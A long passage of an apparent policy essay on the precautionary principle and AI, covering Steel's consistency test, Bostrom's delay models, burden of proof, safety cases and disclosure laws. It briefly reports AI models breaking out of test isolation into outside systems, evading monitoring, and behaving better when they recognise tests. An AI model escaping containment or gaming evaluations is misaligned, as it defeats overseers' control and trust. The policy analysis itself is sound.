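No rule can satisfy all of these conditions at once. The conflict comes mostly from the Archimedean condition, which is about trade-offs. Suppose one pesticide is clearly less likely to kill people than another but gives a poorer harvest. The Archimedean condition requires some pair of pesticides like this to be exactly as good as each other. But under the precautionary rule, people should still prefer the safer one, so the two would have to be both equally good and not equally good.

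Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic but rejects several of the premises. The proof assumes that the decision-maker can list the possible outcomes, but many writers think precaution matters most when people cannot, as with chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer. The weak rule also compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. It would therefore prefer an option with a 10 percent chance of each of three equally bad disasters to an option with a 20 percent chance of just one, which no sensible defender of precaution would accept, because the preferred option is more dangerous overall.

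Boyer-Kassem's main objection is to the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof and which is not a standard part of decision theory. People who think some outcomes are too terrible to trade against ordinary benefits already reject this condition, so the theorem cannot show that they contradict themselves. Peterson replied, and Boyer-Kassem stood by his objections in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

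The objection has since regained some force. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves similar results without assuming that people can compare every pair of likelihoods or values. One of these results requires neither dominance nor total order. A defender of the precautionary principle therefore can't answer the objection merely by saying that extinction and a cure for cancer are hard to compare, which is how many people would describe the choice about AI. Stewart uses the choice of whether to slow AI research as an example of severe uncertainty, since slowing it might prevent extinction or might delay great improvements in the lives of millions.

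The theorems count against a rule that gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority. Its defenders can keep it by refusing all trade-offs, but then even an enormous medical benefit could never justify a slightly larger chance of disaster, once that chance was above the negligible level. Few people live by such a rule, as Harsanyi's example of the traveller to Chicago shows. The theorems do not count against giving catastrophes extra weight, as Buchak does, because that view already allows trade-offs.

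### Steel's consistency test

The philosopher Daniel Steel uses the term "dilemma objection" for the combined charge that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones contradict themselves. He rejects several common replies to the charge of contradiction, including the proposal to require a minimum amount of evidence of harm before the principle applies. This requirement rules out far-fetched dangers, but the contradiction returns when the evidence that a precaution has harmful side effects meets the same minimum.

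Steel also rejects Sandin's suggestion that each use of the principle concerns only the danger at hand. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics is taking a precaution against infection, and on Sandin's account the risk of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no good reason to leave a plausible and serious side effect out of the decision. He also does not think it helps to say that avoiding harm matters more than doing good, because a government that causes harm by regulating has failed to avoid harm.

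His own answer is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the standard that recommends a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means that a government chooses the least costly of the precautions that meet this requirement. Efficiency makes sense only among measures that would deal adequately with the threat, since otherwise the government would always choose the least costly measure, even if it were useless.

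Steel uses climate change as an example. It could severely harm many millions of people, which he counts as catastrophic. A carbon tax strong enough to limit it would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050, which he does not count as catastrophic. A rule against catastrophes therefore recommends the tax without forbidding it. This answers Sunstein's third step, because side effects count against a precaution only if they meet the same standards of severity and evidence as the original danger.

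The philosopher Neil Manson identified a weakness in this answer in a review of Steel's book. "Catastrophic" is vague, and Steel does not explain how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. The example works because nearly everyone would agree on how to classify those two outcomes, but an AI pause is harder to classify.

### The test applied to an AI pause

Suppose a rule requires governments to act if a scientifically plausible mechanism could lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control, and the proposed action is a pause in training frontier AI. Lost profits and slower economic growth do not count against the pause, because they are nowhere near as bad as extinction. Delayed cures are more serious, but deaths from existing diseases during a pause of a few years would not end humanity either.

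The pause can also fail the test by making loss of control more likely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists many ways a pause could backfire, and several of them lead to the harm the pause is meant to prevent. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret programmes. An exemption for national security could shift it to the military. Chips and methods could keep improving during the pause, making progress sudden and harder to control once it ended. Bostrom also fears that the apparatus needed to enforce a long halt could push the world towards totalitarian rule, which might be permanent.

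The danger depends on who pauses. The table applies Steel's test to the three kinds of pause that Bostrom distinguishes.

| Kind of pause | How it might increase the danger | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer uses up its lead on safety work | Very little, because the pause ends when a rival catches up | Passes, but may last only months |
| One government stops its own companies | Less careful developers elsewhere get ahead, or the military carries on | Fails if this is as plausible as the original danger |
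| Governments agree on a halt and verify it | Someone cheats, or progress is explosive afterwards | Depends on the inspections and on how the halt ends |

This result is more useful than Sunstein's because it distinguishes between the options. But it also depends heavily on how much evidence the test requires. If any conceivable route to extinction is enough to rule out an option, every kind of pause fails and so does carrying on, which brings back Sunstein's paralysis. Steel can avoid this by requiring better evidence or recommending a different precaution. Stronger isolation for dangerous tests, for example, passes easily because there is no plausible way for it to cause extinction. It would also be preferable to a pause on grounds of efficiency if it gave enough protection, but nobody has shown that it would for a superintelligent system.

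### The benefits that delay would cost

Many critics of precaution in AI object that it would sacrifice too many benefits, not that it is contradictory. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued in a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, that precautionary rules would slow AI research and keep useful products from the public. They wanted governments to start from the observation that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks. That is a reasonable starting point for a translation program or a tool that reads X-rays. But people worry about losing control of advanced AI because the risks might not be modest or reversible, and the record of ordinary innovations can't settle whether they are.

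*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, makes a similar argument. It warns that precaution can stifle innovation and give governments an excuse for protectionism, and it recommends separate rules for each application of generative AI. Such rules suit a system that gives medical advice or sorts job applications, but they are a poor fit for loss of control, in which a system acts outside the application its owners intended.

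The philosopher Max More turned the complaint into a rival rule, the proactionary principle, which he first set out in 2004. He holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity. He argues that governments should assess risks by the available science instead of popular fears, and should count the opportunities lost to a restriction as well as its direct costs. More also says that restrictions should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm. Steel takes a similar view on proportionality, and someone who thought loss of control fairly likely could use the proactionary principle to defend strict regulation. More differs from Steel mainly in favouring going ahead by default when the evidence is poor.

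Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about extinction, has made the most detailed case that delay is harmful. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will soon die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks an aligned superintelligence, one that shares human goals, could cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

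His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, their death rate falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Building it raises average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where *x* is the chance of disaster. This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years instead of 1,360, the limit would be 33 percent.

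In a more realistic model, people can wait while safety research lowers the chance of disaster each year, but some die before they can benefit. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
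| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The eight-month entry shows how the model works. If the starting risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes about 2 percentage points of risk. But in the model, 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and each would have had an 80 percent chance of benefiting, so waiting also loses about 2 percentage points of expected benefit. The two effects nearly cancel, so only a short wait is worthwhile.

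When Bostrom extends his model, caring less about the distant future lengthens some waits, and expecting a much better quality of life shortens them. He also thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he suggests reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When the model includes safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date in advance.

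### How far the numbers can be trusted

Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the numbers, and says the models do not by themselves support any policy. The results depend heavily on the assumed life extension. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of eight months if success brings 1,400 years of life, but almost 11 years if it brings 60, which is still half as much again as people have now.

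Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year so that people have an average of 40 years left to live. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's population, because most people alive today are not close to death. If risk fell by a tenth each year, a short wait would become worthwhile at a starting risk of about 6 percent using the real death rate, compared with about 19 percent using the model's.

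Another problem is that the simple model uses only the average. By that measure, a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people would be better than no launch if the survivors lived for 1,400 years, since the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Most people would reject such a launch, and Bostrom doesn't recommend it. He also compares the interests of different groups, and concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch.

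The assumption that only people alive now matter has the greatest effect on the result. If future generations count as well, extinction destroys far more than the lives of the present population, while a ten-year delay sacrifices hardly any of the future. Bostrom himself argued in a 2003 paper that, on that view, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises him for publishing the calculation for existing people first and leaving the one that includes future generations for later, because policymakers might act on the first alone.

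Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He suspects that ordinary people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, not a survey result, and people who are seriously ill might answer differently. But his objection exposes a gap in the surgery comparison, because a patient chooses the operation, and a surgeon who operated on everyone without asking would be committing a crime.

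Bengio answered the argument from lost benefits before Bostrom's paper appeared. If AI quickly doubled life expectancy but put everyone at risk of death, he thinks the bet would not be worth much, and it would be better to "find the cure for cancer a bit later". But by Bostrom's arithmetic, doubling 40 years of life to 80 would justify any risk of death below 50 percent if only the lifespans of people now alive mattered. Bengio's reply is much stronger if future people also matter, or if the delay is short and makes the system considerably safer. He does not claim that delay is harmless, and he accepts that people could benefit immensely from AI they know how to control.

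The harm caused by delay is therefore a reason to reject some precautions, but not precaution in general. It is a strong argument against a permanent ban, and against a long pause in which researchers learn little. It is a weak argument against a pause of a year or two that removes a good part of a substantial risk, even on many of Bostrom's own assumptions.

### The careless rival

The second cost is that a careful developer may lose the race. McGinnis argued in 2022 that regulation aimed at AI's existential threat would be hard to enforce worldwide, and that states ignoring it would gain an advantage over those that complied. He preferred government support for research on safe AI. The race has since intensified, and Druzin and colleagues cite the arrival of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-Max as one cause.

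Whether the risk of being overtaken should stop a careful company from pausing depends on how careless its rival is. Suppose the company's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster if it launches now and a 2 percent chance if the company pauses first. The rival's system has a 10 percent chance of causing one, and only the first system to launch matters. If *q* is the chance that the rival overtakes during the pause, the total risk after pausing is 2 + 8*q* percent, so pausing reduces the risk only if *q* is below 37.5 percent.

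But if the rival's system also had a 5 percent chance of causing disaster, a pause would reduce the total risk unless the rival was certain to overtake. Being overtaken makes a pause dangerous only if the rival is more reckless than the company would have been without the pause. Companies have an obvious motive to believe this of each other, and each can then use the others' supposed recklessness as a reason to hurry.

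A developer's own interests can make this worse. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. Someone who expects to die within a few years and cares little about later generations has less to lose from a disaster. So the people who decide when to launch may not choose the best date for everyone else.

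If both developers pause, the rival's system becomes safer too and finishing first matters less, so the objection from competition is a better argument for joint action than for carrying on. Bengio says that if countries could coordinate perfectly, they could "just" apply the precautionary principle and avoid any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrollable system. He adds that the danger from an uncontrolled superintelligence would cross borders, so it would not matter which country had built it.

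Joint action depends on governments believing in the danger, as does Des Browne's proposal to prohibit superintelligence. Inspections can reassure a government that would stop if its rivals did, but they won't persuade one that thinks the danger is slight. Bengio fears that leaders will treat a rival's dominance as a concrete threat and loss of control as a speculative one. He therefore wants more research on the danger as well as treaties.

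Although Bostrom has doubts about pauses, he considers a limited agreement to pause plausible. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced when dangerous systems were close to being built, the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres were idle. Until governments reach such an agreement, competition is a serious reason against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker reason against measures that hardly slow a developer down, such as monitoring its own models.

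### The versions that survive

Sunstein's objection defeats a general rule against all possible risks, but not the weak version of the principle, which never required anyone to act against every risk. The objection also does not defeat every ban. A ban on reproductive cloning is consistent because nobody has identified a comparable danger in not cloning people. A worldwide ban on superintelligence could be consistent too if governments could enforce it without creating a similar danger, but a ban in one country probably would not be.

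Steel's proportionate version also withstands the objection, and unlike the weak version, it can require action. But to apply it, a government must compare the dangers of acting and not acting, including what rivals would do, so it has to judge likelihoods. Sunstein's later rule for catastrophes involves much the same comparison.

Sunstein suggests making a modest principle more definite by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. On that scale, the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered outside systems support compulsory isolation and monitoring of similar tests more strongly than they support a halt to all frontier training.

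## Burden of proof and the evidence needed to act

Sunstein's proposal to match precautions to the strength of the evidence assumes that somebody has gathered the evidence. When there is little evidence, the outcome often depends on who was responsible for supplying it. People arguing about this "burden of proof" tend to treat three separate questions as one: who must produce the evidence, how strong it must be, and what people may do until it is available.

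Suppose that, based on the evidence, a new AI system has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. If the standard of proof is "more likely than not", the company may go ahead whether critics must prove danger or the company must prove safety, because the system is 70 percent likely to be safe. Only a stricter standard, such as 99 percent confidence in safety, would stop it. Shifting the burden of proof matters most when there is no evidence, because the side that had to produce it loses.

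### The Wingspread statement

The best-known call to shift the burden of proof is the Wingspread statement of January 1998. SEHN, the American environmental health network that convened the meeting, published the text and the reasons behind it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The participants thought that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove that a product had caused the damage. The statement therefore places the burden on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

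A handbook included in an appendix by California's environment agency (CalEPA, 2003) criticizes the law for treating dangerous products as "innocent until proven guilty". Criminal courts presume innocence because convicting an innocent person is a grave wrong. A chemical cannot be wronged, although its makers and users lose something if a government bans it by mistake.

The Wingspread statement does not specify how strong the proponent's evidence must be. SEHN's introduction to it refers to vouching for an activity's "harmlessness", and the Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) uses the same word in a formal policy. Hardly any activity could meet that standard. The World Charter for Nature had set a more workable one in 1982, requiring proponents to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. The Wingspread statement is also vague about what to do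 until the proponent has met the burden of proof, since "precautionary measures" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban.

Some campaigners now apply the statement to AI. In August 2026 the American environmentalist Kyler quoted the statement's sentence on the burden of proof in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, and argued that AI developers should carry that burden. He wants the dangers rigorously evaluated before there is damage to repair, but does not say what result would be good enough.

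### Nuclear tests and a pulp mill

Judge Christopher Weeramantry gave a practical reason for shifting the burden of proof in a dissent published by the International Court of Justice (1995). New Zealand had asked the court to re-examine French nuclear testing deep under two Pacific atolls, fearing that the fractured rock would leak radioactive waste into the sea. France had allowed only three limited scientific investigations at Mururoa and none at Fangataufa, where the larger explosions had taken place. Weeramantry argued that environmental law cannot work if one side has to prove a danger while the side creating it holds most of the information about it. He saw the precautionary principle as the law's way of dealing with that problem.

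He thought more than a bare accusation was needed. In his discussion of radioactive waste at sea, he wrote that the burden of proof shifts once a danger is "within the bounds of reasonable possibility". Those who claim the activity is safe must then show that it is. He thought the court could have protected New Zealand provisionally in the meantime.

Weeramantry considered this reversal of the burden well enough established for the court to apply, but he did not rely on it. He found that New Zealand had produced enough evidence to require an answer even under the ordinary rule. The majority did not reach the question. According to a summary by the International Court of Justice, the court rejected the request by 12 votes to 3 because the 1974 judgment that New Zealand wanted to reopen concerned atmospheric tests, not underground ones.

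The International Court of Justice addressed the burden of proof in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had authorised a large pulp mill on the river that forms part of its border with Argentina. Argentina argued that the two countries' 1975 treaty took a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to establish that the mill would not cause significant damage. The court held that whoever asserts a fact must establish it, and that a precautionary approach may help to interpret the treaty but does not reverse the burden of proof.

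The judgment partly meets Weeramantry's concern, because the court expected the other side to hand over relevant evidence it held. The court also found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform Argentina and negotiate, but that once the talks had failed, it could go on building at its own risk before the court ruled. Argentina lost its claims about damage to the river for lack of convincing evidence. *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, by a judge who voted with the majority, criticised the court for not dwelling on the precautionary principle.

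*Pulp Mills* weighs heavily against the claim that precaution automatically puts the burden of proof on AI developers. But the case concerned one treaty that did not mention reversing the burden, and governments can still reverse it in a law or a new treaty. Weeramantry cited the 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic as an example. If France and Britain wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea, they had to report studies showing that it would not endanger people or marine life.

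His argument about information fits AI well in one respect, because developers hold the training records, test results and logs of what their systems did. Outsiders learned of the July 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic largely because the companies disclosed them. The argument fits poorly in another respect, because France could have let geologists study its atolls, but no company has records that show how a superintelligence would behave. A duty to produce evidence would make developers disclose what they know and give them a reason to find out more, but it would not guarantee that the answer exists.

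### How drug makers came to carry the burden

American drug law shows that legislators can settle the three questions separately. In 1937, more than 100 people died after a company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which no law had required it to test for safety. In 1938, Congress required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, the company could usually start selling by default.

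That default nearly let thalidomide onto the American market. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled the application from September 1960, kept finding the data inadequate, and each time the company had to resubmit, which restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to explicitly approve a drug before it could be sold, and raised the standard by demanding substantial evidence that the drug works.

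Companies can meet this standard because the law lets them gather evidence in stages, usually by testing a drug on animals, then on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds or thousands of patients. The system also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done patients little good. When people with AIDS demanded earlier access to experimental treatments in the 1980s, the FDA loosened its rules for life-threatening diseases but kept the burden of proof on companies.

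An AI system can be dangerous before it is released, as when OpenAI's models entered another company's systems during an internal test. A drug regulator can wait until the maker wants to sell a pill, because the pill harms nobody while it stays in the laboratory. To guard against loss of control, an AI developer would have to produce its evidence before training or testing a dangerous system, when it has the least evidence available.

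Drug regulators approve drugs without ruling out rare, serious side effects. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean thousands of cases once millions took it. The FDA accepts this risk because doctors report side effects after approval and the maker can withdraw the drug, whereas no one could withdraw a superintelligence that had escaped control.

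### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter demand on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control (text in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). By June 2026 the Institute listed about 134,000 signatures.

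This is a strong version of the precautionary principle. It clearly bars anyone from building the technology in the meantime, but it is less clear about who must produce the evidence. A drug company can meet its burden by running good trials and convincing one agency. Under the statement, a developer could do everything right and still be blocked because scientists elsewhere disagreed. The signatories also do not explain how many scientists make a broad consensus, or who would count them.

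| Rule | Who must produce evidence | How strong | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wingspread statement (1998) | The proponent | Not stated | Unspecified precautionary measures |
| Weeramantry's dissent (1995) | The complainant, then the state creating the danger | A reasonable possibility of danger, then a showing of safety | Provisional protection |
| *Pulp Mills* (2010) | The party asserting the fact, with help from the other side | Convincing evidence | Building may continue at the builder's risk |
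| US drug law, 1938 | The maker | Evidence of safety | Sale after 60 days unless the FDA objects |
| US drug law, 1962 | The maker | Evidence of safety and substantial evidence that the drug works | No sale, but staged trials |
| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Not stated | Broad scientific consensus, plus public support | Prohibition |

McGinnis opposes regulation partly because experts have not agreed that the threat from AI is real, while the signatories oppose superintelligence because experts have not agreed that it would be safe. Both sides ask for a consensus, so while experts remain divided, whichever side has to show one will lose. Both arguments start from the same state of the science, so deciding which side must show a consensus is a policy choice that has to rest on which mistake would be worse.

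The condition about public support does not require evidence, and a perfectly safe system could fail it. It resembles Häggström's demand that most people agree before anyone takes the risk on their behalf. In the institute's poll, released with the statement, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, reported with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), 69 percent supported a conditional prohibition. Campaigners published both polls, and questions that mention safety tend to attract cautious answers, but the majorities are large.

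The declaration also contains a more limited rule, which calls for independent review before the development of any highly autonomous system whose "controllability is not obvious". Existing laboratories could keep working on systems they can plainly control, and reviewers could prohibit other systems.

### Safe enough, and how to show it

The standard objection to all such rules, which Holm and Harris make, is that nobody can prove a negative. Nobody can prove that an activity is absolutely safe, but regulators avoid this problem by requiring less than absolute safety. A passage that Weeramantry quoted from Agenda 21, the action plan that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, lets states store radioactive waste near the sea if scientific evidence shows that it "poses no unacceptable risk". Somebody must still decide how much risk is acceptable, but evidence can then show whether an activity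 stays within that limit.

Testing alone can demonstrate only modest levels of safety. If a system has a chance *p* of failing in each trial, the chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to about 5 percent when *n* reaches 3/*p*. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To reach the limit that Price takes from aviation, one in 10 million, the engineer would need about 30 million. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is false if the system recognises tests and behaves better in them. Even one realistic trial of a superintelligence would carry the risk that the trial was meant to measure.

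Engineers in other dangerous industries combine tests with reasoning about how the system works. They write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain made offshore oil companies write safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. An operator might claim that workers can shelter from a fire until they escape. The operator divides this claim into smaller ones about walls, smoke and lifeboats, and supports each with tests or calculations. The regulator then looks for gaps in the argument. British officials wanted the shelter's chance of failure to be no more than about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is a much weaker standard than proof that it could never fail.

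A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service was safe, and treated the work as a paper exercise. An AI company that had spent billions on a system would be similarly tempted to assume it was safe, so safety cases need a critical reviewer with the power to reject them.

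In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer of advanced AI might use in a safety case. They work much less well for superintelligence than for today's models:

- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe. This can be convincing for a weak model, but a superintelligence would almost certainly have the ability.
- Safeguards would stop it. They would have to withstand a system better than its guards at finding flaws, and OpenAI's isolation failed in July 2026 against much weaker models.
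- The system could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to. Developers would need to know its goals, and good behaviour is poor evidence of them if the system can tell when people are watching.
- Other AI systems that people already trust have judged it safe. The developer must then explain why those systems deserve that trust.

Nobody can make a convincing safety case for superintelligence with present methods, which the UN's scientific panel considers unreliable even for highly autonomous systems. Better methods might change this. If researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings, the argument from trust would become much stronger. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed building systems whose safety a computer could check by mathematical proof. Such a proof would cover every situation in its mathematical description of the world,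 which no series of tests can do, but the system could still cause harm if that description or the definition of harm were wrong.

Russell, who signed the superintelligence statement, denies that it is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice it would be a ban for as long as nobody could meet the requirement, which could be decades. That does not make it unreasonable, since a city that refuses to open a bridge because engineers cannot calculate how much weight it can hold is also imposing a ban of unknown length. But supporters should defend the requirement as a ban, justify its drawbacks, and explain what research would end it.

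### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

People also disagree about how much evidence governments need before they regulate AI. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before taking highly committal measures.

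Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on an unprecedented accident until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the one that destroyed it. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore systematically neglect some risks.

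Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". To illustrate the parallel with AI, Casper and colleagues print a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI next to a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and ask readers to guess which is which.

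The wording is very similar, but that shows only that people can misuse a demand for evidence. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for evidence that already existed. The evidence on loss of control is much weaker. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors had industry affiliations that the essay did not disclose. Readers should know this, but it does not refute the essay's argument.

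The most useful contribution of Casper and colleagues is to distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits a food company. Process rules govern how they do it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Legislators in several places have since made some of these compulsory.

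A further argument for requiring developers to document risks is that they have a legal reason not to. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to record possible dangers, because a document such as an engineer's email can lose a company a lawsuit if it shows the company knew of a hazard. If every developer had to document its risks, and courts could compare companies' records, staying ignorant would no longer be the safer choice.

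In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested after his veto, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) come closer to this position than the earlier essay might suggest. They count prediction, simulation, historical comparison and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as observed harms. They recommend more transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful incidents, all of which Casper and colleagues also list. They take no position on any particular bill. The two groups agree on most of what governments should do first, but still disagree about how much evidence would justify a substantive restriction.

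Process rules also burden developers, and Casper and colleagues probably understate this for small ones. A more important weakness is that paperwork does not stop a dangerous system. The distinction between process rules and substantive restrictions also disappears for superintelligence. A duty to submit a safety case is a process rule in form, but it works as a prohibition if no developer can write an acceptable one. Someone who thinks substantive restrictions need strong evidence should therefore ask for it before imposing that duty, while someone who puts the burden of proof on developers will see no need for such evidence.

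### Acting early and acting late

The *International AI Safety Report*, like the UN panel, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Waiting for evidence can leave governments unprepared, but measures they take too early may turn out useless or unnecessary. The British scholar David Collingridge described a similar problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

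Collingridge used the motor car as an example. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Nobody then could have written good rules on exhaust fumes or suburban sprawl, and by the time these problems were obvious, whole cities had grown up around the car. Bommasani and colleagues draw a related lesson from the early internet, where the first design choices shaped what later policymakers could do.

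In Collingridge's dilemma, changing a technology late is usually expensive but possible, since a determined government can still rebuild a city. An advanced AI system might resist being changed, which could make late correction impossible. This strengthens the case for acting early, but it does not give regulators better knowledge at that stage. A rule written in 2026 for systems that nobody has built could easily address the wrong problem, as a rule about the dust raised by early cars would have.

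Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people could correct, introducing them gradually and limiting the harm from mistakes, so that people could learn by trial and error. He preferred this to a ban or to waiting. For AI, this favours keeping older systems available as replacements, and not letting a hospital or power grid depend on a model that its operators cannot switch off. It also counts against building superintelligence at all for now, because people can learn by trial and error only if they survive their mistakes.

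Governments can also decide in advance which evidence would trigger which response. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a researcher who has written on AI risk, called such rules "if-then commitments". For example, a government might require a halt to a training programme if tests showed that a model could copy itself to outside computers and avoid removal. A sceptic who expects this never to happen gives up little by agreeing, and a worried researcher gets a response agreed before a crisis. The arrangement depends on monitoring that catches the trigger in time, which OpenAI's monitoring failed to do in July 2026.

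## Precautionary measures proposed and adopted for AI

If-then commitments are meant for evidence that may appear later, but governments must also judge which measures are reasonable on the evidence they already have. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out five tests for this. The Commission wrote them with the environment and health in mind, but they also suit AI, where the options range from published safety plans to a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

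### The Commission's five tests

Before the tests apply, somebody must have identified a potentially dangerous effect, and scientists must have evaluated it as fully as they can without being able to determine the risk. The scientists need not agree. The Commission wants decision-makers to take account of a minority view if the people who hold it are credible, a condition that the warnings about loss of control easily meet. A precautionary measure should then be:

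1. proportional to the level of protection the government has chosen, without aiming at zero risk
2. non-discriminatory, so that comparable situations get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference
3. consistent with measures in similar fields, including fields where the science is complete
4. based on the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting, which include public acceptance as well as money
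5. open to review as the science develops, with research continuing in the meantime

The first test depends on a political decision about how much risk people should bear. No government has announced what chance of losing control of AI it would accept, so people can apply the test to AI only roughly. The Commission also expects governments to look for less restrictive measures that protect people equally well, and for safer products that could replace the dangerous one. It warns that a total ban may be disproportionate, but accepts that a ban is sometimes the only possible response.

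### Disclosure and incident reports

The mildest measures require developers to tell the public and the authorities what they are doing. California adopted the first such state law for frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI policies (*California SB 53*, 2025). About 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their top speed, would need 100 days to perform that many operations. Developers of such models must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

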